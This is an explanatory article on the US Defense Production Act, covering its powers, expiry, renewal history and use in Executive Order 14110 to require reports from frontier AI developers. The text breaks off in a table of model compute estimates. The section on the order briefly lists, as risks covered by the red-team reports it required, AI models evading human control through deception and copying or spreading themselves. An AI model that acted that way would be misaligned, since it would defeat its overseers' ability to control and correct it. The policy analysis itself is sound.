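# The Defense Production Act, its renewal votes, and its use to oversee artificial intelligence

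## What the Defense Production Act allows and which of its powers expire

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is a US federal law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Congress passed it in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents have used it for purposes ranging from expanding missile production to speeding up deliveries of baby formula, according to *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, whose nonpartisan staff advise Congress. The Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, decide who receives scarce supplies, pay for new production capacity and demand information from businesses.

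In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law, to make the developers of the most powerful AI models report to the federal government on their training runs and safety tests, which no AI statute required. Most of the Act is currently set to expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. What a president can demand from an AI company under the Act, and for how long, depends on the wording of a few sections, only some of which expire.

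The original Act had seven titles, or main divisions. Titles II, IV, V and VI expired in 1953, and the general power to requisition property expired with them. Congress formally repealed all four in 2009, according to the U.S. Code (2023), the official compilation of federal statutes. Titles I, III and VII remain. The Code numbers their sections differently (section 101 of the Act is 50 U.S.C. 4511), but officials and lawyers mostly use the Act's own numbering.

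### Title I: priority and allocation

Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, gives the president two separate powers. The first lets him give priority over all other business to any contract he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and require "any person he finds to be capable" of filling such an order to accept it. These prioritised orders are called rated orders. The second power, allocation, lets him control how suppliers distribute or use their goods, services and facilities, and attach whatever conditions he thinks the national defence calls for.

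A rated order requires a company to put one buyer first but leaves it free to decide what to do with the rest of its output. An allocation does not require the government to buy anything. The Commerce Department's regulations provide for three types of allocation: a set-aside, which makes a company reserve capacity for future rated orders; a directive, which orders a company to do something or stop doing it; and an allotment, which caps the quantity available for a given use. Neither power covers employment contracts, so the government can require a company to do a job but cannot use section 101 to force its engineers to work on it.

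Before using Title I to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. He must also find that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on civilian distribution. A rated order for a fighter jet or a software licence does not control how a material circulates among civilians, so it needs no finding of scarcity.

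Even where the condition applies, presidents have met it with little trouble. President Donald Trump made the findings for medical supplies in March 2020 and for meat and poultry that April, and Biden made them for infant formula ingredients in May 2022. In each document, reprinted in the U.S. Code, the president briefly describes the shortage and then finds in a single sentence that the goods meet the criteria. Section 101 does not require the president to publish evidence or ask Congress first.

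The government has rarely used its allocation power, though exactly how often is unclear. The Congressional Research Service lists "allocating scarce medical supplies" among the Federal Emergency Management Agency's actions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the agency's April 2020 rule keeping respirators, masks and gloves from export was titled an allocation order. This evidence conflicts with the Conference Board's *Reauthorization of the Defense Production Act*, a May 2025 backgrounder from a business research group, which says no president has invoked allocation since the Cold War.

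### Who holds the powers

Presidents seldom exercise these powers personally. Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama signed on 16 March 2012, divides the Title I powers among six departments by type of resource:

| Department | Resources under its control |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Food, livestock, plant and veterinary resources, farm equipment, fertiliser |
| Energy | All forms of energy |
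| Health and Human Services | Health resources |
| Transportation | Civil transport |
| Defense | Water |
| Commerce | Everything else |

AI chips and computing services are in none of the first five categories, so they fall to Commerce. Before a department uses its share of the power, a cabinet secretary must determine in writing that the programme promotes the national defense. The Secretary of Defense does this for military programmes and space, the Secretary of Energy for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for everything else.

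The same order gives the financial powers of Title III to the heads of agencies that buy for the national defense, and makes the Secretary of Defense manager of the fund that pays for the use of those powers. It also gives each agency head most Title VII powers, including the power to require information, to carry out the work the order assigns.

A later president can change this division by executive order. In March 2020 Trump set part of it aside for the pandemic. He first confirmed that Health and Human Services was in charge of all medical resources, and nine days later he gave Homeland Security the same powers over them.

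### How a rated order works

Most rated orders fall under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), a regulation in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency within the Commerce Department, administers it, and the Bureau's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* sets out the procedures for placing, accepting and performing rated orders for industrial resources. Commerce lets the Pentagon and a few other agencies put ratings on their own contracts.

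A purchase order becomes a rated order when it includes a priority rating, a required delivery date, the signature of someone with authority to place it, and a statement that the order is for national defense use and that the recipient must follow part 700. The rating begins with the letters DO or DX, which set its rank. A symbol after the letters identifies the programme, such as A1 for aircraft or A7 for electronic and communications equipment.

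According to a guide for industry from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a DO order goes ahead of unrated commercial orders when needed to meet its delivery date, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The vast majority of Pentagon contracts carry a DO rating. DX is for the very few programmes the Secretary of Defense designates.

Suppose the Army sends a manufacturer an order for radios rated DO-A7. The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing (10 for a DX order), and it must accept unless one of the grounds for refusal in part 700 applies. If it can't otherwise deliver the radios on time, it must delay unrated work until they are on schedule. It must also place the Army's rating on its own orders for chips and other parts for the radios, and its suppliers must do the same with their orders. The rating can therefore reach firms that have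 never dealt with the Army and may not know that their products have military uses.

The company still gets paid. Section 707 of the Act forbids it to charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders, or to discriminate against rated orders in other ways. The same section protects the company if a commercial customer sues for damages over a late delivery caused by a rated order.

The priority power is routine in defence contracting. The Conference Board says a DPA clause is standard in nearly all eligible Pentagon contracts, and lists the B-2 bomber, Air Force One and mine-resistant vehicles among the programs the power has supported. Most contractors that receive a rated order wanted the contract anyway. Using the power against a company that objects to the work is much less familiar.

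A company that wilfully disobeys an order under the Act commits a crime, punishable under section 103 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Part 700 also draws on the Selective Service Act, the military conscription law, which sets penalties of up to $50,000 and three years in prison for violating its own provisions on priority orders. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction. The fines are trivial for a large company, but an injunction or the prosecution of a manager would probably matter much more.

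### Title III: loans, purchases and subsidies

Title III gives the president financial tools to expand the supply of things the country needs for its defence. Section 301 lets him authorise guarantees of private loans, section 302 lets him lend directly, and section 303 covers purchases, promises to purchase, and subsidies. The recipients must be businesses in the United States or Canada or, in certain circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom.

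From 2014 to 2020, Congress typically put $50 million to $70 million a year into the DPA Fund, the Treasury account behind Title III, according to The Conference Board. Since fiscal year 2020, it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities, according to the Congressional Research Service, including $10 billion in a single pandemic relief law. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. Recent programmes have focused mainly on critical minerals, munitions and energy, and Biden also invoked the Act to promote semiconductor production.

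Title III requires an act of Congress when section 303 spending on a single industrial shortfall passes $50 million, but the president can waive this requirement during a national emergency or on determining that a shortage would severely impair national defence. Biden waived it in February 2023, and Trump waived it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026. The stronger limit is in the sunset clause, under which Title III authority has effect in any year only to the extent that Congress has appropriated money in advance.

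Officials have also gone beyond the tools that Title III explicitly lists. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, putting the Pentagon in line to become the rare-earth mining company's largest shareholder. The company's filings cite section 303, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the section does not explicitly authorise equity investments. For an AI company, Title III is mostly a possible source of finance, for instance for chip production. It does not let the government order a company to do anything.

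### Title VII: information and agreements

Title VII contains the Act's general provisions, two of which bear directly on AI. The first, section 705, was the legal basis for the 2023 reporting duty. It lets the president obtain information from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act. He can do this by regulation or subpoena, and can require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Commerce ordinarily uses section 705 to survey industries, for example to find out whether domestic suppliers of a component could keep up with military demand.

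The government can collect information under section 705 with fewer conditions than section 101 imposes. It does not have to place an order or find that anything is scarce. The information must, however, serve the enforcement or administration of the DPA, and the legal argument over AI reporting is largely about how broadly to read that requirement. A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government must in most cases keep what it collects confidential, and a breach of that duty also carries a fine of up to $10,000.

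Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to divide up production or pool information, which might otherwise break antitrust law. Companies that act within an agreement's terms gain a defence against antitrust claims. The sponsoring official must normally consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission beforehand and obtain the Attorney General's approval.

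### The meaning of "national defense"

Title VII also defines "national defense", the term on which the rest of the Act depends. The current definition, as reproduced by the Congressional Research Service, covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", military or critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Congress built this list through amendments over several decades.

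The breadth of the definition determines how widely every power that refers to it can be used. In a May 2022 memorandum on infant formula, for example, Biden reasoned that the closure of one Abbott Nutrition plant had disrupted the supply of formula, that the disruption threatened a national supply chain, and that the failure of that chain would undermine critical infrastructure essential to the national defense, which he took to include public health. This reasoning allowed the government to use a law written for the Korean War to give formula makers priority for their ingredients.

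The Act's definition of "national defense" does not mention artificial intelligence, but a government lawyer could argue that it is covered under military production, critical infrastructure, or "any directly related activity".

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" has turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. The Conference Board also reports the opposite view, that a flexible law lets a president respond to emergencies nobody could have listed in advance. Both views may be right about the effects, but Grabow has the stronger case on the text, since it is hard to name an important industry that the definition clearly excludes. The firmer limits come from the individual sections, the money Congress provides, and the expiry date.

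### What expires and what stays

Section 717 is the sunset clause. Under its terms, in the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*, Titles I, III and VII all terminate on the date it names, except for four sections:

| Section | U.S. Code | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 50 U.S.C. 4514 | Rules out wage and price controls under the Act unless Congress authorises them, and restricts the use of Title I to compel private help with chemical or biological weapons |
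| 707 | 50 U.S.C. 4557 | Shields companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid, and forbids discrimination against rated orders |
| 708 | 50 U.S.C. 4558 | Allows voluntary agreements, with a defence against antitrust claims |
| 721 | 50 U.S.C. 4565 | Provides for national security review of foreign takeovers and certain other foreign investments, and lets the president block them |

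The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States carries out the reviews under section 721. Its authority is part of the DPA, but the committee operates separately from the rest of the Act.

Everything else in the three titles expires, including rated orders and allocation, the penalties in section 103, all of Title III, and section 705. Section 702, which defines national defense, also expires, so a lapse would leave section 708 in force without its accompanying definitions.

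Section 101(c) lets the president require priority or allocation of materials, equipment and services to maximise domestic energy supplies, if he finds that they are scarce, critical and essential and that the aim cannot reasonably be achieved without compulsion. This power would also survive the DPA's expiry, because a separate law of December 1975, printed in the U.S. Code as a note to section 101, preserves it. But that law preserves the power as it stood on the day of enactment, when it covered only materials and equipment. Congress added services in 1991, and on a literal reading that addition would expire with the Act.

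Congress has moved the sunset date many times, most recently in a stopgap funding law. An August draft of the law, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaces 30 September 2026 with 11 December 2026 and changes nothing else in the DPA. Trump signed the law on 2 September, the day after the House cleared it, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If Congress does not extend the December date, the government could still block a foreign purchase of an American AI company and sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers. It would lose the DPA's power to demand reports from those developers or place new rated orders with them, although contracts already made under the Act would remain in force.

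## Renewals from 1950 to 2018: what Congress cut, what it added and what it let lapse

Congress gave the Defense Production Act an expiry date from the start, as it had done with the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, on which it modelled the Act. A power with an expiry date lapses unless Congress renews it, so a president who wants to keep it needs majorities in both houses each time the date approaches, and members can use that moment to demand changes. To end a permanent power, Congress would have to pass a repeal, which the president could veto.

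The Congressional Research Service counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a longer history from the same agency, lists every law through 2018 that moved the Act's expiration date. The list has 52 entries after the original Act, so the 53 probably includes the Act itself. Fifteen of the 52 laws moved the date by less than four months, and presidents signed 24 of the 52 after the previous date had passed.

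Many of these laws were clean extensions, which changed only the expiry date. The table below covers the main exceptions, along with two laws that amended the Act between renewals. Each length runs from the old expiry date to the new one. "P.L. 83-95" means the 95th public law of the 83rd Congress.

| Law | Extension | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| P.L. 82-96, July 1951 | 11 months | Weakened price controls; barred the government from building and running defence plants |
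| P.L. 82-429, June 1952 | 1 year | Allowed wage and price controls only in certain circumstances |
| P.L. 83-95, June 1953 | 2 years | Renewed Titles I, III and VII and let the other four go |
| P.L. 91-379, August 1970 | 22 months | Carried a separate act that allowed wage and price controls |
| P.L. 96-294, June 1980 | 13 months | Added energy to "national defense" |
| Exon-Florio amendment, 1988 | None | Let the president block foreign takeovers |
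| P.L. 102-99, August 1991 | 11 months, mostly backdated | Ended the longest lapse |
| P.L. 102-558, October 1992 | 3 years 7 months | Abolished Congress's joint committee on the Act |
| P.L. 103-337, October 1994 | None | Added emergency preparedness to "national defense" |
| P.L. 108-195, December 2003 | 5 years | Added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| P.L. 111-67, September 2009 | 5 years | Added homeland security and infrastructure aid to foreign nations; created the Defense Production Act Committee |
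| P.L. 113-172, September 2014 | 5 years | Narrowed that committee's work; restored a $50 million limit in Title III |
| P.L. 115-232, August 2018 | 6 years | Widened the review of foreign investment, which does not expire |

### The cuts of 1951 to 1953

In September 1950, Congress gave President Harry Truman far broader powers than the Defense Production Act grants today. He could requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force settlements in some labour disputes and restrict consumer and home loans. He used these powers lightly until China entered the Korean War that November. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history written for the Army War College, Truman then created an Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. Wilson oversaw nineteen agencies that together controlled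 prices, approved wages and allocated steel, copper and aluminium to manufacturers.

In April 1951 Truman asked Congress to renew the Act and strengthen his control over wages, prices and rents. Most businesses opposed him. Congress extended the Act for a month, then on 31 July gave him a weaker law. It restricted price ceilings and stopped the government from building and operating defence plants. An amendment by Senator Homer Capehart of Indiana also let companies raise prices to recover costs they had incurred under the Act, which undercut the purpose of the ceilings. Truman was angry about the changes but signed because the old law was due to expire that day, and a veto would have left him without any of its powers in the middle of a war.

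Bell connects the Capehart amendment with the rising steel profits behind the 1952 wage dispute. Truman seized the steel mills during that dispute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. By then the Korean War had reached a stalemate, and many members of the House did not want to renew the Act at all. Congress extended it for one more year but tightened the conditions on wage and price controls and cut the budgets of many of the agencies that ran them.

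The largest cut came in 1953. The titles on wages and prices and on labour disputes ended on 30 April, and those on requisition and credit ended on 30 June. The renewal that President Dwight Eisenhower signed on 30 June kept only Titles I, III and VII. Most of the nineteen mobilisation agencies closed. The dates in the 1953 law, as Neenan and Nicastro report them, show that the four titles ended that year, not in the 1955 renewal as Bell says.

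These expiries removed the most intrusive powers in the Act. But Eisenhower had campaigned against direct controls, defence production was meeting current needs and ceasefire talks were under way, so Congress was taking away powers that the president did not want. The expiry date still mattered, because a permanent law might have left those powers unused but available to a later president. The expiries are often the first evidence cited for the sunset clause as a check, but 1951 is a better example of Congress restraining a president against his will. Truman wanted more power because the country was at war, and he had to accept less because the Act was about to expire.

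### Renewals that added powers

For the next fifteen years or so, renewal was mostly routine. Congress passed seven two-year extensions in a row from 1956 to 1968. The 1956 law added a policy of spreading defence industry across the country so that a single nuclear weapon could not destroy it, but added little to what a president could compel.

In the summer of 1970 it took Congress three laws to agree on an extension of the DPA. The last of them, in August, also contained the Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which authorised the president to control prices, rents, wages and salaries. Congress had let earlier wage and price controls lapse seventeen years before. It did not revive Title IV of the DPA, and it gave the new powers their own expiry date. President Richard Nixon used them a year later to impose a freeze.

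Presidents next used the Act for energy, before Congress amended it to cover energy production. In 1974 Nixon used it to give the builders of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority access to materials, and in 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to fund research into making fuel from coal and natural gas, according to *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. After three short extensions in early 1980, Congress passed the Energy Security Act that June. It added energy production to the definition of "national defense" and classed energy as a strategic and critical material, which made energy projects eligible for Title III's loans and purchases. President Ronald Reagan later cut off funding for Carter's synthetic fuel corporation and sold it, but the wider definition stayed in the law.

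Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers through the Exon-Florio amendment of 1988, which was not part of a renewal, as the DPA was not due to expire for another year. Members were worried about Japanese investors buying American defence firms. The amendment, now section 721, gave a statutory basis to reviews that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States had been carrying out under executive orders. Congress later exempted the section from the sunset clause, so it no longer needs renewal.

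The definition of "national defense" also kept growing. In 1950 it covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency "directly or indirectly and substantially concerned" with defence. By 1992 it had become a list of programmes: military and energy production, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. Three more additions followed, which the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense attributes to growing concern in Congress about infrastructure, supply chains and the erosion of domestic industry:

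- In 1994 Congress added emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act. It did this in the annual defence policy law, P.L. 103-337, without touching the expiry date.
- In 2003 it added the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, in the same law that renewed the Act for five years.
- In 2009, again in a five-year renewal, it added homeland security and infrastructure assistance to foreign nations.

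Once emergency preparedness counted as national defence, the Federal Emergency Management Agency could use the Act after natural disasters, and according to Bell, it often did. Agencies used it to give priority to contracts for hurricane protection in Louisiana in 2013 and for disaster relief in Puerto Rico in 2017.

The Hudson Institute also credits President Barack Obama's 2012 executive order with expanding the definition. This looks like a mistake, because the order uses the definition Congress had already enacted, and Neenan and Nicastro date the most recent amendment to 2009. Congress itself therefore made each of these additions to the statute, which matters for judging the sunset clause.

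Some members objected. In early 2001 the government used the Act to keep natural gas flowing to California utilities that faced blackouts. Senator Phil Gramm, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called it the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" and warned that states might invoke national security to escape the results of their own bad policies. His committee was one of the two responsible for renewing the Act, but that October, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, Congress extended it for two more years. At the next renewal, in 2003, Congress widened the definition again.

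### The lapse during the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, eight days before the Act was due to expire. Congress extended it to 30 September, then missed that deadline too. *Public Law 101-407* (1990), which President George H. W. Bush signed on 4 October, moved the expiry to 5 October, keeping the Act in force for about a day. *Public Law 101-411* (1990), signed on 6 October, moved it to 20 October. The Act then lapsed until 17 August 1991. It was therefore out of force for the whole of the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991 and stopped fighting at the end of February.

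The government could still make companies put military orders first. On 8 January 1991, eleven weeks into the lapse, Bush signed the White House's *Executive Order 12742* (one online copy misprints the year as 1990). It declared that to meet national security needs the government "may place orders and require priority performance of these orders". For its authority it cited four provisions outside the DPA:

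- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948. Its provisions on priority orders appear beside the DPA's own in *Statutory Authority*, a Commerce Department compilation.
- 10 U.S.C. 4501 and 10 U.S.C. 9501, which dealt with wartime orders for the Army and the Air Force.
- 50 U.S.C. 82, a law on naval procurement from the First World War.

The administration issued the order nine days before the bombing began, which suggests that it meant to cover the gap. The order covered only part of it. The DPA's priority power is broader than the one in section 18, as Neenan and Nicastro note, citing the Commerce Department's regulations. The older laws deal with filling military orders. They don't replace the loans and purchases in Title III, and they do little for a civilian agency that wants generators after a hurricane.

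When Congress renewed the Act in August 1991, it made the renewal effective from 20 October 1990, as though there had been no gap. It has often done this after a lapse. Backdating can clarify the legal status of orders the government placed during the lapse, but it doesn't help an official at the time if a company refuses an order.

The August 1991 renewal lasted only six weeks, and the Act lapsed again from 30 September to 6 December 1991 and from 1 March to 28 October 1992. Going by the dates Bush signed the laws, it was in force for little more than four months of the two years after 20 October 1990. The Congressional Research Service usually mentions only two lapses in the past 40 years, those of 1990–91 and autumn 2025, and describes them as "at least two". Its own chronology contains more than a dozen lapses, most of them lasting days or weeks. The dates alone don't show how much each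 lapse mattered, since Congress may have backdated some of the later renewals as well.

The Act's expiry had little effect on military orders, where the Pentagon most needed compulsion, because the president used similar powers under other statutes. Expiry is a more serious threat to uses of the Act that no older law covers, including most of the purposes Congress has added since 1980.

The R Street Institute's *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that the country does not need the Act for a strong defence. The United States won both World Wars without it, because Congress passed special laws when a president needed them. The Gulf War seems to support this argument only in part, because Congress passed no special law in the winter of 1990–91 and Bush depended on statutes already on the books. Even in 1950, with American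 troops under attack, Congress took seven weeks to pass a law after Truman requested it, and food shortages appeared around the country while it debated. A president with no such statutes to use might wait much longer than R Street's argument allows for.

### Who watches the Act between renewals

Congress can use a renewal to correct abuses only if it knows how presidents have been using the Act. The original law created a Joint Committee on Defense Production, made up of members of the House and Senate banking committees, to review the Act's programmes and advise on new legislation. Congress last funded the joint committee's staff in 1977 and formally abolished it in 1992.

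This left the job to the House and Senate banking committees. They were given the bill in 1950 because it dealt largely with prices, wages and credit. Those controls ended in 1953, but the committees kept the Act. The Pentagon is its heaviest user, but the armed services committees, which know the Pentagon best, have no formal responsibility for it. The Hudson Institute quotes a retired congressman with long defence experience as saying that "virtually no one, including me, really understands the Defense Production Act".

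In the 2009 renewal, Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee, a group of executive branch officials, to advise the president on using the whole Act effectively. Obama's 2012 order named seventeen members, including eleven cabinet secretaries, the attorney general, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency and the director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security chairs the committee, which must report every year to the House and Senate banking committees.

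The committee was an odd choice to oversee the Act because its members run the agencies that use it. Its reports could still have given Congress a regular account of what those agencies were doing. Five years later, in the 2014 renewal (P.L. 113-172), Congress confined the committee to the priority and allocation powers in Title I and rewrote the annual report to match. The report must describe plans for emergencies that might call for those powers, include the current regulations and recommend any changes to the law. It no longer has to assess how the government uses Title III money or section 705 demands for information. The law also requires the chair to appoint one full-time federal employee to coordinate the committee's work, which is a small staff for a body that spans most of the cabinet.

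Congress has been slow to enforce other duties too. Every department with Title I powers must issue regulations on how it will use them. The Pentagon, which holds those powers for water, still had only a preliminary draft in November 2018. The regulations for voluntary agreements date from 1981, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency was still independent. The Hudson Institute found no single list of the times the government has used the Act and no comprehensive study of its effects on the defence industry, so members voting on a renewal would struggle to find out what the last one led to.

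The 2014 law tightened one part of the Act, Title III. It restored the $50 million limit on spending and required the president to make the necessary findings himself instead of delegating them. Presidents have since waived the limit several times, but the law was still an attempt by Congress to take back some control, and it is hard to find as clear an attempt in any other renewal after 1953.

### Standing tool or widening power

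Supporters of the Act argue that the government needs to have it ready. The Hudson Institute points to the Korean War, when American aluminium output roughly doubled in four years, and to 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American soldiers and Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq a DX rating, which moved their steel orders ahead of others.

The institute is less confident about the Act as a way to rebuild industry over the long term. It notes that the United States still has serious problems in shipbuilding, microchips and critical minerals after billions of dollars in DPA spending, and that the Act has worked mostly as a stopgap. That is a good argument for keeping a power to put urgent orders first, but a weaker one for Title III as a permanent source of subsidies, at least until someone measures what the subsidies have achieved.

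Presidents have fewer ways to compel a company under the Act today than Truman had, but they can use the remaining powers on many more occasions because the range of permitted purposes has grown. The Act of 1950 was hardly limited: Truman could set the price of steel, which no president has been able to do under the DPA since 1953. Grabow, a critic of the Act, subtitles his Cato Institute essay "From Limited Wartime Tool to Broad Executive Economic Power", and the second half of that description fits the record better than the first.

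Bell, writing for the Army, shares libertarians' concern about this growth. He argues that the focus on disasters has weakened the Act as a means of preparing for war and turned it into a "panacea" for national emergencies. He suggests taking emergency preparedness back out of the definition, which would be a larger restriction than any Congress enacted in a renewal between 1953 and 2018.

Grabow and Bell make the stronger argument about the Act's purposes, though Congress is at least as responsible as presidents for expanding them. The changes to the definition in 1980, 1994, 2003 and 2009 each added purposes and removed none, and three of the four came in laws that also renewed the Act. Congress could have used those renewal deadlines to limit presidents' authority, but it chose to give them more. The sunset clause worked against Truman because a majority in Congress wanted to restrain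 him. When most members liked what a president was doing, or weren't paying much attention, Congress used renewals to widen the law.

Congress has also objected to uses of the Act by restricting their funding. Under Obama, the Navy joined a plan to use the DPA to help start an advanced biofuels industry, which Senator John McCain called an "alarming departure" from the Act's traditional use. In the annual defence policy law for 2013, Congress restricted the money for a Title III biofuels project, without having to wait for the Act to expire or threaten its other powers. Such a restriction is probably easier to use than expiry against a programme that depends on public money, but it would do much less against a power that costs the government almost nothing to use, such as demanding information.

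### The 2018 extension

The last renewal of this period was section 1791 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. It moved the expiry date from 30 September 2019 to 30 September 2025. This six-year extension was the longest in the Act's history, and because Congress passed it more than a year early, the next deadline was just over seven years away. The same law substantially changed the review of foreign investment, adding new kinds of transactions and making some filings mandatory. Neenan and Nicastro treat the 2014 law as the last major renewal to reform the Act.

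Between March 2020 and September 2021, federal agencies used the Title I powers at least 73 times in response to COVID-19, according to a Government Accountability Office count that Neenan and Nicastro cite. The measures on infant formula followed in 2022 and the AI reporting duty in 2023. Congress could have amended the Act at any point, but no renewal deadline forced it to vote on any of these uses while they were new.

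Section 705 may also outlast the rest of the Act. Its text lets the president demand information for two years after the Act ends, although the sunset clause does not exempt it. Neenan and Nicastro concluded that, under the 2018 law, this power would continue until 30 September 2027 even if Congress let the other powers expire in 2025. On the same reading, if the Act expired on 11 December 2026, the power would last until December 2028.

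## The 2023 executive order and the duty to report on frontier models

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, almost two years before the Defense Production Act was due to expire. Most of the order instructed federal agencies on their own work on AI, but Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to require private companies developing the most powerful AI models to report to the government. It cited the Defense Production Act as the authority for this requirement.

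Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House in July 2023, and eight more companies had joined them by October. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying the July commitments, though an executive order is less permanent than that word suggests, since the next president can revoke it. The order still changed the companies' legal position, because they could drop a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, but wilfully refusing a demand under section 705 of the DPA is a crime.

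### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential "dual-use foundation models". It also applied to any company, person or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster.

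The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, with many possible uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was covered even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse to help design a weapon.

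Developers had to give the government information on three subjects:

- any current or planned work to train, develop or produce such models, and the physical and digital security protecting the training process;
- who owned and held the model's weights (another name for its parameters), and how the company protected them, since a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer;
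- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2(a) covered tests "the company has conducted" but did not require companies to run any, so a company that had never tested whether its model helped with biological weapons would have had no results on that to report.

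The owners of computing clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location, and computing power. Developers often train large models on another company's cluster, so a single training run could lead to reports from two firms, with the developer reporting on the model and the owner on the cluster.

Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. For these rules Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act rather than the DPA. That act lets a president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency, and Biden's report to Congress, *House Document 118-75*, ties the provisions to the existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The DPA's expiry date therefore affected the reports from American developers and cluster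 owners but not the cloud rules.

### The compute thresholds

A company cannot know for certain whether a model will be dangerous before training it. It can estimate how much computing the training will take, so the order used compute to decide who had to report. Commerce was to define the exact technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, these interim thresholds applied:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
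|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. It is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, when the numbers are in floating-point form, the usual way computers store decimals. The order also counted operations on whole numbers. The first threshold, 10^26, is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

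The thresholds for models count a total, while the one for clusters is a speed, so the two can be compared by working out how long a run would take:

training time = total operations ÷ (maximum speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical maximum speed that chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, partly because chips sit idle while data moves between them. At full speed, a cluster with a maximum of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^26 operations in 1 million seconds, or about 11.6 days. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, it would need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. It would pass the biological threshold in about 42 minutes at that rate.

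A developer could also have to report a model trained on a cluster that was itself too small to report. With half the computing power, the training run would take about 58 days at the same utilisation, which is not unusually long for a frontier model.

Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if each performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which some developers also use in training, so about 50,000 chips would be enough in that format. The order did not specify a number format, which left room for argument about whether clusters between those two sizes met the threshold.

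### Which models crossed the line

Most AI companies do not publish how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate it. The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Where it can, Epoch AI calculates compute from the size of a model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Otherwise it estimates compute from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this last method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

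| Model | Developer | Announced | Estimated training FLOP | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Low precision |
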